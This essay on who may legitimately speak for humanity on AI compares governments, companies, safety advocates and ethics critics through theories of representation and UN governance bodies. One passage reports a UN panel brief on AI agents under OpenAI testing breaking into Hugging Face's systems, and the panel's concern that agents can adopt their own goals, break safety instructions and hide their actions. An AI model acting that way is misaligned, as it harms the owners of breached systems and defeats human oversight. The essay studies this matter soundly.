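# Who can claim to speak for humanity on AI? Safety advocates, companies, governments and ethics critics compared

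## The objection that nobody elected them, and how to test it

Safety campaigners, technology companies, governments and academic critics all claim in some form to speak for humanity on artificial intelligence (AI), but humanity has never voted for any of them. The mandate objection is that they have no right to speak or decide for humanity because humanity never authorized them to. A mandate here means permission to act or speak for a group, which the group gives through a procedure it accepts. The objection is older than the dispute over AI, and political theorists developed many of the tools for judging it while debating charities and protest movements.

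### From Oxfam to AI

The best-known version dates from September 2000, when The Economist's *Anti-Capitalist Protests* (2000) asked "who elected Oxfam", the British aid and campaigning charity. Demonstrators had disrupted the World Trade Organisation's meeting in Seattle the previous November and followed the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to their spring meetings. They were about to gather in Prague, where the two institutions would meet again. The writer seems to have been less bothered by the marches than by their results. Seventeen clothing companies had settled a lawsuit over working conditions on the Pacific island of Saipan, the World Bank had lost a project in China because of a pro-Tibetan campaign, and officials had involved groups such as Oxfam in designing debt relief for poor countries. The article argued that Western governments ultimately answer to voters,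 and asked who holds the activists accountable.

People were already voicing this worry in April 2000, when Prospect published *The backlash against NGOs*. The article looked back to the 1997 land-mines agreement, which 122 countries joined after about 1,000 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had lobbied for years. Their coordinator, Jody Williams, told the signing ceremony that together they were a superpower.

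People who repeat the Oxfam question tend to leave out how much The Economist conceded. It had no objection to protesters who were "merely stating their case", and it allowed that even concessions won by pressure might be acceptable if they really helped the world's poor. It disputed that they did, since stricter labour rules in Saipan could drive the factories elsewhere and China paid for its project itself. The question therefore combines several complaints (no vote, no way to remove the activists, too much force, doubtful benefits), and an actor can be guilty of one without being guilty of the others. The article also ends by saying that the protesters were winning partly because they reflected a broader public mood, which is hard to reconcile with calling such groups "very often unrepresentative".

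People have since asked the same question about AI. Anderson Cooper of CBS asked Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who had elected him and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Amodei answered that no one had (Fortune, 2025). *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues that company executives and federal officials alike make high-stakes choices without political accountability. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) objects to the whole project of building machines that could replace people, writing that "No one voted for this". *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch, makes the related complaint that narratives about long-term catastrophe avoid legitimate democratic questions.

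Objecting that someone lacks a mandate is different from objecting to their motives, though people often make both complaints together. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects the common suspicions that companies warn of danger to hype their product, distract people from present harms, or seek rules that shut out competitors. Even if he is right, a sincere executive would still have no mandate from humanity, whereas even a cynical minister who won an election has one from the voters.

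### The actors

Safety advocates are people and groups, such as Pause AI and ControlAI, who press for limits on advanced AI because they fear catastrophe or human extinction. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and their lobbies press lawmakers on the industry's behalf. Governments make binding rules inside their borders, and the powerful ones make choices about AI that affect people far outside those borders. Ethics critics are scholars and groups who focus on harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation, and often distrust the debate about extinction.

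These labels describe which concerns people emphasize, and many people hold both kinds. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) warn that the perceived conflict between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" makes it easy to slip into us-and-them thinking.

### Authorized, alike, or useful

"Representing humanity" can mean that people authorized an actor, that the actor resembles them, or that it serves their interests. This division simplifies a scheme from a 1967 book by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, which Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2006) summarises and criticises. Pitkin classed authorization, accountability and acting in others' interest as ways of "acting for" people, and likeness and symbolism as ways of "standing for" them.

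The singer Bono, who campaigns on African debt, trade and AIDS, shows how someone can represent people in one sense but not in others. Laura Montanaro's book *Who Elected Oxfam?* uses him as a running example. No African electorate chose him, and he lives far from the people he speaks about, both geographically and in his circumstances. But he may have contributed to the G8 governments' promise to double their funding against poverty and disease in Africa. If he did, he passes the test of interests, though he fails the tests of authorization and resemblance.

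Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly, a body of ordinary people chosen by lot to learn, deliberate and then recommend or decide. Its members would resemble humanity by design, though nobody would have voted for them. Safety advocates, by contrast, have historically worried that taking up the public's everyday concerns would push extinction risk off the agenda, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" is slang for ordinary people). An advocate can agree with the public that AI should slow down, but for quite different reasons.

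Serving people's interests seems the most important of the three meanings, but it is also the hardest to use as a test here. Every actor says it serves humanity. Whether slower AI development would do so depends on how dangerous the technology is and what people would lose by waiting, and both are disputed.

### Representation as a claim

Saward proposes treating representation as a claim that someone makes and others accept, reject or ignore, rather than as a fact that elections produce. A *maker* puts forward a *subject*, the person or body said to represent others. Maker and subject are often the same, though a party's press office can make the claim for its candidate. The subject stands for an *object*, the group as the maker portrays it, and the maker presents the claim to an *audience*. Saward distinguishes the object from the real people behind it, whom he calls the *referent*. A politician's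 picture of the voters is no more the voters themselves than a Rembrandt self-portrait is Rembrandt. In one of his examples, the anti-globalization protest in Genoa, the demonstrators (makers) set up themselves and their movements (subjects) as representatives of the oppressed (object) before Western governments (audience).

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement for keeping humans in charge of AI, fits the scheme fairly well. The coalition behind it is both the maker and the subject of the claim, and runs from Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute to the American Federation of Teachers and a congress of Christian leaders. The object is a humanity that wants to stay in charge. The audience is presumably lawmakers, companies and the wider public. The referent is some eight billion people, most of whom have never heard of the declaration. The long and varied list of endorsers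 also helps the claim by suggesting that the coalition resembles the people it describes.

The *constituency* is the people the maker speaks for. Saward's 2006 article does not clearly distinguish the constituency from the audience. *Saward's Concept of the Representative Claim Revisited* (Guasti and Geissel, 2019) does, and the distinction matters a great deal for AI. Guasti and Geissel observe that the German government treats the German Farmer Association as the voice of farmers, while some farmers reject it. Similarly, when a parliament invites a company head or a safety researcher to testify, the invitation shows that an audience accepts them, but it is no evidence about whether the constituency does.

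People can always contest a claim about themselves. Saward calls this "reading back" and gives the retort "who are you to tell me what I want?" as an example. He also describes a silencing effect, in which the claimant speaks in the group's place and the group's absence starts to look natural.

Guasti and Geissel examined 284 claims made by the Frankfurt council for foreign residents between 2006 and 2017. The council asserted a link between itself and a constituency in only 20 percent of them. In 11 percent it accused someone else of failing to represent people. In the remaining 69 percent it asserted no link, and either spoke up for an interest or value or simply made a proposal, such as "more park benches are needed". Much of what people say about AI probably asserts no such link either. Someone who says that AI development should slow down has made a proposal, and "nobody elected you"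 is a poor answer to it. The objection becomes relevant once the speaker adds that humanity wants the slowdown. It also applies to critics. Lovely follows "No one voted for this" with the assertion that people would not vote for it if they could, which is itself a claim about what people want.

### Acceptance as a test

Saward (2016), in *Fragments of equality in representative politics*, judges the democratic legitimacy of a representative claim by how far the appropriate constituency keeps accepting it under open and uncoerced conditions. People must accept the claim voluntarily and without threats, rival claims must be available, people must be able to contest claims, and the system must not shut out whole groups. Low acceptance in an open society is therefore strong evidence against a claimant, whereas high apparent acceptance under a repressive government is weak evidence of legitimacy.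 Where no free test is possible, Saward allows a second-best judgement in favour of claimants who work to create these conditions. His examples are Ken Saro-Wiwa, who campaigned for marginalised groups in Nigeria, and Aung San Suu Kyi during her opposition to Burma's military rulers.

This is a test of democratic legitimacy and of nothing else. A constituency can freely accept somebody who is wrong about everything.

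"Legitimacy" has two senses. In the normative sense, it is the right to hold a role or exercise power. In the sociological sense, it is the public's belief that an actor has that right. A survey can measure this belief but cannot by itself establish the right. Saward's test connects the two senses by starting from public acceptance and giving it normative weight only when people were free to refuse.

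Elections are an unusually good way to register acceptance, because they give each voter an equal say and a regular chance to dismiss the winner. But they can also fail to show acceptance. Frankfurt's foreign residents elect their council under state law, so its authorization is beyond question, but in 2015 only 6.2 percent of eligible voters took part. People stay home out of indifference or ignorance as well as disapproval, so Guasti and Geissel go too far when they infer that the other 93.8 percent do not support the council. Still, a body has a weak claim to its constituents' acceptance when almost all of them ignored its election, even if the law authorizes it.

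Saward points out that unelected claimants can do some things that elected ones find hard, such as taking up a single neglected grievance, reacting to a sudden event, and speaking across borders. Speaking across borders is relevant to AI because no electorate includes everyone the technology affects.

### Who really stands behind a self-appointed representative

Acceptance by "humanity" is hard to observe, so it helps to look at who supports an actor in practice. Montanaro studies self-appointed representatives, who claim to represent others without being elected or appointed by an elected body. Martin Luther King Jr. was one. His congregation and fellow activists encouraged him to lead, but he spoke for Black Americans far beyond those circles. An objection based only on the lack of an election would therefore apply to King too.

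She asks whom any such figure claims to represent (the *claimed constituency*) and who has the power to approve them and hold them to account (the *authorizing constituency*). Bono's claimed constituency is Africans who live with poverty and disease, but his authorizing constituency is the membership of ONE, the campaign he co-founded, which counted more than seven million members in 2016.

People give non-electoral authorization by joining an organisation, donating to it or supporting it in other ways. The organisation is accountable to them to the extent that they can demand reasons and withdraw their support. Montanaro thinks such loose arrangements can be adequate because self-appointed representatives mostly lack coercive power and have to rely on publicity, advocacy and persuasion. Closeness to a community can also help by making it easier for people to complain. She has argued that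 community members may care less about whether a representative shares their race or gender than about whether that person communicates with them and gets results, which makes resemblance a less useful test.

She warns that a representative authorized by donors or investors may come to feel more responsible to them than to the people it claims to speak for. The Economist's *Sins of the secular missionaries* (2000) offers a possible illustration. A young man in Somalia hands a visitor a card that reads "NGO". Asked what his organisation does, he replies "Whatever they want", and explains that he is waiting for funds before he makes a project.

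Montanaro wants critics to treat such groups as representatives, because a representative has obligations to the people it claims to speak for, whereas a mere association has obligations only to its members. She does not conclude that the groups should stop speaking for others. She would then check how far the two constituencies overlap, and how the group's work affects both the people it names and everyone else. A group that speaks for people who already have plenty of influence may make a democracy less equal.

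Any actor that claims to represent all of humanity will always be backed by only a small fraction of it, whether donors, shareholders or the citizens of one country. Such actors can differ in how unlike the rest of humanity their backers are, and in whether anyone else has a way to be heard.

### Acting for people and acting well

The Stockholm political scientists Erman and Furendal set a stricter standard in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*. They reserve the term *democratic agent* for a body that decides on behalf of others with their authorization. Authorization can be direct, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or delegated, as when the governments of member states appoint the European Commission. Even a private organisation that no public has voted for can be authorized by delegation. The International Committee of the Red Cross,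 for example, has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor how states apply humanitarian law.

An *agent of democracy*, in their terms, strengthens values such as transparency, accountability and inclusion without being authorized to decide for others. They suggest that AlgorithmWatch may already be one. A technology company could become one too, if its commitments are more than "ethics washing", a show of principle to win customers' trust. But good conduct alone will not make it a democratic agent, even if it faithfully conveys citizens' concerns in an international negotiation, because its authority would not come from the right source.

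Erman and Furendal also sort non-state actors by the authority they hold:

| Authority | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Others trust the actor's judgement about what counts as knowledge | OpenAI and DeepMind, whose research papers inform regulation |
| Market | Economic weight that influences political and business decisions | Microsoft, through its purchase of GitHub and its investment in OpenAI |
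| Moral | A mission to promote goals that people generally see as good | The Red Cross |

The kinds of authority overlap, and a frontier developer usually has both epistemic and market authority. The distinction still matters because states have typically delegated tasks to bodies with moral authority. Erman and Furendal therefore think that NGOs, and possibly expert bodies, might one day receive a real mandate over some part of AI governance, but they rate companies' chances as bleak. The weak point in this forecast is its reliance on what people "generally see as good". Most people agree about protecting the wounded in war, but there is much less agreement on the goals of AI policy, and safety advocates and ethics critics would each propose different ones.

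Saward disagrees with Erman and Furendal about whether acceptance can stand in for authorization. A popular campaigner whom nobody appointed can do well on Saward's test but cannot be a democratic agent on Erman and Furendal's account. The Frankfurt council has formal authorization but a poor record of acceptance. Part of the conflict goes away because the two theories differ in scope. Erman and Furendal set conditions for deciding on laws and policies for other people, while Saward's test also covers those who only speak for them, and it seems reasonable to ask more of someone who decides.

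### Who counts as affected

The stricter standard rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. For Erman and Furendal, governance is democratic to the extent that affected people have a direct or indirect say on equal terms. In the case of AI, the principle requires these people to choose the goals of governance together, not just comment on an agenda someone else has set. It explains what seems wrong when one country's voters or one company's board make choices that people in other countries have to live with.

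Its main difficulty is deciding who counts as affected. Guasti and Geissel give the example of a new park bench. It might affect only the people who sit on it, or also those who enjoy the look of it or like to know that others can sit. It might even affect every inhabitant of the city, and visitors too.

The people affected by a new AI model are much harder to identify than those affected by a bench. They include its users and perhaps workers whose jobs it changes, people who live beside the data center, and writers whose text was used in training. Who is affected also depends on the decision, because releasing a model affects different people from banning it, so nobody can list the voters before knowing the result. One solution is to include everyone whom any available option might affect. For a risk of extinction, that clearly means all of humanity, but for most other questions it gives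 billions of people a say in matters that will barely affect them. Future generations raise a further problem because they can neither vote nor check claims made in their name.

The principle also cannot settle the dispute between the actors, because deciding who has a stake means taking a side on what AI does, and each actor has a different view of that. If safety advocates are right about the risk of extinction, every living person has a stake in each frontier training run. Ethics critics who doubt that risk would look first to the people whom automated systems already screen, watch or underpay.

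### Questions for every actor

Five questions come from these theories, and they apply unchanged to a protest group, a company, a ministry and a university department.

- **Who authorized it?** Election counts, and so does delegation by an elected body. A full answer also names the people who had no part in the procedure.
- **Who can remove it, or make it give reasons?** The people with that power may be voters, members, donors, shareholders or a court, and they may have little in common with the people it claims to represent.
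- **Whom does it resemble?** Priorities and circumstances matter here along with nationality, class or gender.
- **Who accepts its claim?** Officials' acceptance and the constituency's acceptance need separate answers, as does the question of whether people were free to refuse. Polls are one imperfect sign, such as the figure Austin cites of 63 percent of Americans in favour of a pause in AI development and data center construction.
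- **What power does it hold?** Stating a case is different from changing what other people must live with, and the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein goes so far as to argue that, for a group like Oxfam, election is beside the point and the use of power is what needs judging.

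## The case for governments: election and delegation

Citizens authorize an elected government by voting, and they can dismiss it at the next election. The public cannot dismiss the head of a frontier AI developer or the director of a campaign group. Governments can also delegate part of their authority to international bodies and make laws that bind even people who disagree with them. In its strongest form, the case for governments is that only they may decide about AI on other people's behalf, while everyone else may advise, lobby or protest.

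### Why the source of a rule matters

Google and the European Union (EU) have both declared that AI should not reinforce biases. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) use this example to argue that democratic legitimacy may depend heavily on who adopted each statement and what entitled them to do so. EU citizens elect the parliament that helps make EU law, whereas Google's users have no such control over the company's guidelines, which it can drop when it likes.

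Erman and Furendal write in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI should arguably be under democratic control because it affects everyone. In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026), they compare soft law, such as declarations and guidelines, with binding hard law, and argue that effective and legitimate governance needs robust legal frameworks. This favours states, since only they can enact such law. But in the same chapter they warn that control by powerful states or corporations could entrench global hierarchies.

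States have real power over AI companies when they choose to use it. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, points to American export controls on advanced chips, which limit who can obtain the computing power to train frontier systems. In January 2025 the Biden administration also put controls on the weights of some advanced models (the learned numbers that make a model work). The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. Chesterman sees this as a sign of how contingent state power is. The reversal is also roughly how electoral accountability should work, since a new government brought a new policy, although presumably few Americans based their vote on rules about model weights.

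Governments do not always want to use this power. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that an American executive order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and that the EU has postponed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. This may frustrate people who want strict regulation, but the case for governments still holds, because an elected government is also authorized to leave an industry alone.

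### From a Spanish voter to a UN panel

Delegation is supposed to carry a voter's authority up to bodies the voter never sees. The United Nations (UN) created two such bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts who assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments discuss policy with companies, researchers and civil society. For a voter in Spain, the chain runs as follows:

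1. Spanish citizens elect a parliament, and the parliament chooses a prime minister.
2. The prime minister's government appoints an ambassador to the UN, who votes on its instructions.
3. In August 2025 the General Assembly, where Spain has one of 193 votes, adopted a resolution creating the panel and the Dialogue. Spain and Costa Rica had jointly steered the text.
4. The UN Secretary-General recommended 40 people for the panel.
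5. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40, for terms that end in February 2029.

Two UN meeting summaries, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* (2025) and *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), document the last steps in this chain of election and delegation. No company or campaign group can show a comparable chain.

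Voters' control weakens as the chain of delegation gets longer. The Spanish voter chose between parties on taxes, housing and much else, and probably had no view on a UN panel. The General Assembly voted on the 40 names as a single list, so a government could not reject one expert and keep the others. Ukraine abstained and expressed "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, citing links to Russian institutions that included the management of a state-owned bank. Removing a panel member is harder still. A dissatisfied Spaniard can vote against the Spanish government, but its successor would then have to persuade many other governments. Erman and Furendal describe this as the usual complaint about global institutions, that citizens struggle to follow and influence decisions taken several levels above their daily lives.

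The chain also gives the two bodies little authority. The panel may inform governments but cannot bind them. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies in its first report because they thought recommendations would politicize its evidence. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and neither body is yet a democratic agent in Erman and Furendal's sense, since governments have not delegated any decision to either.

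### Governments that nobody freely elected

Most people cannot delegate authority to a government through free and fair elections. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, estimates that 74 percent of the world's population, or 6 billion people, lived in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50 percent twenty years earlier. This includes the 28 percent of the world's population in closed autocracies, where people have no real multiparty choice of national leader. The rest live under governments that hold elections V-Dem does not consider sufficiently free or fair.

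Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for most of that fall. V-Dem's experts classify India as an autocracy, but its elections are competitive and opposition parties regularly win at state level, so others may reasonably disagree. If India were counted as a democracy, about 56 percent of the world's people would still live under autocracy.

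At the UN, each state has one vote whatever its size or political system. V-Dem counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. A General Assembly majority can therefore include dozens of governments whose people never authorized them, and its support does not by itself show that most of humanity agrees. These governments may still convey something about their people's interests. China's representative asked the new panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran's wanted developing countries to be heard. Many elected governments in poorer countries want the same things. But when an unelected government is wrong about what its people need, they have no safe way to tell the world.

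Elected governments differ in how far anyone can restrain them between elections. The United States is an awkward case because it is home to leading frontier developers. Nord and colleagues no longer class it as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for more than 50 years. Their measure of Congress's power to check the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over a century, while the electoral parts of American democracy stayed stable. If they are right, Americans can still choose and dismiss a president but have less protection against what a president does between elections.

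### One percent of humanity

An American president has a real mandate from an election, but the electorate is a small part of the population that frontier AI affects. Taking the world's population as 8.2 billion:

| Group | People | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone living in the United States | 343 million | 4.2% |
| Americans eligible to vote in 2024 | about 245 million | 3.0% |
| People who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 | 77.3 million | 0.9% |

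More than 99 percent of humanity did not vote for the sitting US president, and about 97 percent were not eligible to vote in the election. Any national leader would do badly on this measure. Even if everyone in India could vote, including children, the electorate would be only about 17 percent of humanity.

The figures matter more for the United States because its choices about AI reach further. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the UN panel's first report, the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. A president who decides how closely to supervise American developers therefore also determines much of the risk faced by people in Nairobi or Lima, who have no say in whether the president stays in office.

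A government may sometimes act in ways that affect foreigners, since almost any law has some effect abroad. If the US government required safety tests for a model built in California, it would be governing a company on its own territory, and people elsewhere might well benefit. Chip export controls are harder to justify by an American election alone, because although they are formally rules for exporters, their purpose is to limit what people in other countries can do. The all-affected principle, read strictly, would give foreigners a say in both decisions. On a more modest reading, a government should at least hear from foreigners before it deliberately restricts them.

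### Clubs, and then the United Nations

Governments can reduce this problem by acting together, but until recently they mostly did so in small groups. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN: the AI principles of the OECD (whose members are mostly rich countries) and of the G20, the group drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none. Those 118 included 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but no member of the Western European and Others group.

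The figure of seven is weaker evidence of exclusion than it seems, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement and only G7 members could have joined them all. The 118 is a better measure, though it leaves out UN instruments such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Chesterman was still relying on the 2024 count in October 2026. Newer groupings also include only some countries. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, and 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

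The UN's AI panel and Dialogue were meant to include everyone, and the General Assembly created them by consensus in August 2025. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, Iraq's delegate demanded developing countries' "full inclusion" in shaping AI governance and said the bloc had already shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks. The United States later insisted on a recorded vote on appointing the panel's experts. Its representative called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and cited American sovereignty. The Assembly approved the list of experts by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members recorded no vote, so about 61 percent of the membership voted in favor.

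The American objection is also about mandate, and part of it deserves consideration, since a country's voters have not agreed to let other governments regulate them. The panel, however, cannot regulate anyone. The United States can fairly demand that the UN not treat the panel's findings as rules, but nobody in the February debate proposed treating them that way.

All 193 member states had a seat at the Dialogue's first session, in Geneva in July 2026. The organizers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments may be out of step with their citizens, or they may speak for people in poorer countries who are less likely to send submissions to the UN; the ranking alone doesn't show which. Tanner and colleagues report that at a discussion later that month, some participants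 called Geneva the first genuine chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found it too abstract.

In September the panel published a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises its findings. The immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control. The brief gave every government an assessment of an American company's failure from a source other than the company, which is useful to a country with no frontier laboratory.

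### Objections from the Global South

A seat in Geneva gives a government no control over what happens in San Francisco or Washington. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, complains that the rest of the world was absent from the meetings that settled who would supervise the leading laboratories, including the White House lunch in September 2026 at which executives pledged to police themselves. *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), argues more generally that states can pass data protection acts and publish AI strategies but still lack "functional sovereignty", because the infrastructure, models and standards remain under outside control. Timcke, in *AI Regulation Paradigms and the Struggle over Control Rights*, similarly describes most of the Global South as net importers of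 AI with little influence over how companies introduce it.

An elected government in a poorer country may have its citizens' full authorization to speak for them but very little power to act on their behalf or make others listen. The US government has the opposite problem, since it has power over many people who never authorized it.

theglobal.blog's *The politics of inevitability* (2026) argues that such countries face a narrowing choice between an American arrangement that makes access conditional on political alignment and a Chinese one that courts them in the language of inclusion. It claims that Pax Silica already decides who may buy computing power. That seems too strong for an initiative whose founding declaration is nonbinding, though American export controls do have some of this effect. The worry about consent is sound all the same. A government that joins a bloc because it cannot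 otherwise get chips has agreed to the terms only in a thin sense.

Developing countries also lost an argument about how much influence governments should have over the UN panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). His bloc wanted governments to have a greater part in nominating the experts and a loose link to the panel through which they could guide its administration and governance. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries.

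Linking the panel more closely to the governments that authorized it would also have linked it more closely to voters, through the elected governments, but it would have given autocracies a way to pressure scientists. The panel is formally independent of governments, but four of its 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. Oweke doubts that it can avoid the industry's influence.

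### A standard for a world without a global election

If most governments were not freely elected, and no election covers humanity, international bodies may need a standard of legitimacy other than election. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) look for a standard stricter than the lawful consent of states but less demanding than the democracy people expect from a state. They consider it unrealistic to hold international bodies to that level of democracy.

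They use legitimacy in the normative sense of a right to rule. An institution has this right if it is morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and if people have a "content-independent" reason to comply or at least not to interfere, meaning a reason that holds whatever they think of a particular rule. Club members who agreed to follow the club's rules, for example, have a reason to obey even the silly ones. Legitimacy in this sense is a lower standard than justice. People disagree deeply about what justice requires, and if each of them supported only institutions they considered fully just, they would never support any institution together.

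State consent is too weak a test because many of the consenting governments are undemocratic and violate their own citizens' rights, so they lack the authority they claim to pass on. Weak states may also consent because staying out would be ruinous. Buchanan and Keohane note that a country must belong to the World Trade Organization to take part effectively in the world economy, and that members must accept many intrusive rules. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, sees the freedom to decline an agreement as the true advantage of a system of agreements between states over global democracy when some have far more at stake than others. That advantage shrinks when declining would do a state too much harm.

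Buchanan and Keohane propose a "complex standard" that first requires an institution to have the continuing consent of democratic states. The institution must also not persist in serious injustice. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its conduct must roughly match its stated goals and procedures. It must be open enough for outsiders to check whether it meets these conditions and to press it to revise its goals. Buchanan and Keohane propose this standard only "for the time being". Keohane later adapted the conditions to places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics.

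The standard is meant for institutions that make rules and penalize violations, so the UN panel and Dialogue face an easier test than the World Trade Organization would. They do fairly well on consent. The EU's members and the United Kingdom welcomed the panel, but the United States, the democracy with the most computing power, objected to it. The two bodies are unlikely to cause serious injustice because they can only publish and talk. Unlike the clubs, they give a seat to the 118 countries that had none, though it is too early to say whether this will change any decision.

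Integrity and openness are less certain. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague resolution, which left open how the panel should adopt its rules of procedure. Britain's representative urged the experts to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish the result. The panel's short thematic briefs, such as the one on Hugging Face, also get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. On balance, the two bodies have a good claim to advise on humanity's behalf, but they would need much clearer rules, and probably American consent, to have a good claim to make decisions for it.

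### Is imperfect authorization better than none?

Defenders of governments can concede most of this and reply that the alternatives are worse. Seventy-seven million votes are few compared with eight billion people, but no public voted for the heads of OpenAI, Pause AI or AlgorithmWatch. Defenders can also cite Buchanan and Keohane, who argue that demanding full justice from an institution before supporting it makes "the best the enemy of the good", because progress toward justice depends on effective institutions.

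Inside a democracy this reply is very strong. If Americans disagree about how American companies should test their models, Congress has a better right to settle the question than the companies or their critics, even if many Americans distrust it. Across borders the reply is weaker, because a national mandate is not, as the comparison suggests, a partial mandate to govern everyone. An American election authorizes a president to govern only Americans. An elected government may even have more reason than a charity to neglect outsiders, since only its own voters can punish it.

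Theorists also disagree about whether "better than none" is good enough. Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, assume that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum and conclude that much of existing global AI governance lacks important properties needed for legitimacy. On that view, a body can be more democratic than its rivals and still fall short. Buchanan and Keohane are more willing to support a flawed institution while trying to reform it. Their approach seems more useful for choosing between existing bodies, provided that supporting the least bad one does not become an excuse to leave it unreformed.

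Governments' best answer is therefore to decide together, since a joint decision draws on many electorates instead of one. For a citizen of Uruguay, the most direct formal channel into a global discussion of AI is probably the Uruguayan government's seat at the UN, and it is hard to see what could replace it other than new bodies, such as assemblies chosen by lot. But governments have so far given the most inclusive bodies the least power. Chatham House considers enforceable international agreements politically untenable for both leading powers at present, because the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights. The Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

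## The case for companies and their lobbies

Where governments do not regulate AI, companies decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Their defenders say companies need no public mandate for this, and point out that nobody voted for the smartphone or the spreadsheet either. They argue that a business in a free society may sell whatever the law allows, and that people who dislike the product can refuse to buy it. Bolt (2026) likewise argues in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* that it is fine that nobody elected Amodei.

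Saward's theory supports the companies up to a point. A company that releases a chatbot isn't claiming to represent anyone by doing so, so "nobody elected you" is a poor objection to a product launch. Elected lawmakers could also have banned the product and have mostly chosen not to. Rogelberg (2026) reported in February, in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, that the United States had no federal rules on AI safety, although 38 states had adopted safety or transparency measures of some kind.

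But legislators may be silent because they approve, because they cannot agree, or because the technology moves faster than they do. Their silence leaves a product legal but doesn't show that the public wants it. And for some products, including new medicines, airliners and nuclear power plants, companies must by law get a public regulator's approval first. Most of these products could kill people if they failed, often people who never bought them.

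Frontier developers' own descriptions of their product place it close to this group. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who had invented nuclear weapons and was merely open to the idea that governments should have a say in their use. The comparison is unfair when applied to a chatbot that drafts emails, but much less so when applied to the systems the companies say they are trying to build.

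### Customers and everyone else

More than a billion people use AI. The largest election ever held, India's in 2024, drew about 640 million voters, so the companies can point to more voluntary acceptance than any government can. Users can also withdraw that acceptance at any time by switching to a rival or giving up chatbots, and a company notices that it is losing customers sooner than a government notices that it is losing support between elections.

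This is evidence that people find the products useful. It is weaker evidence about anything else, because users have only accepted a service on certain terms. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a cover letter has not endorsed the next training run, and no subscription lets users choose slower development. Influence in the market also depends on spending, so a bank that buys ten thousand accounts has more of it than a student on the free version. Some people use AI only because their employer tells them to.

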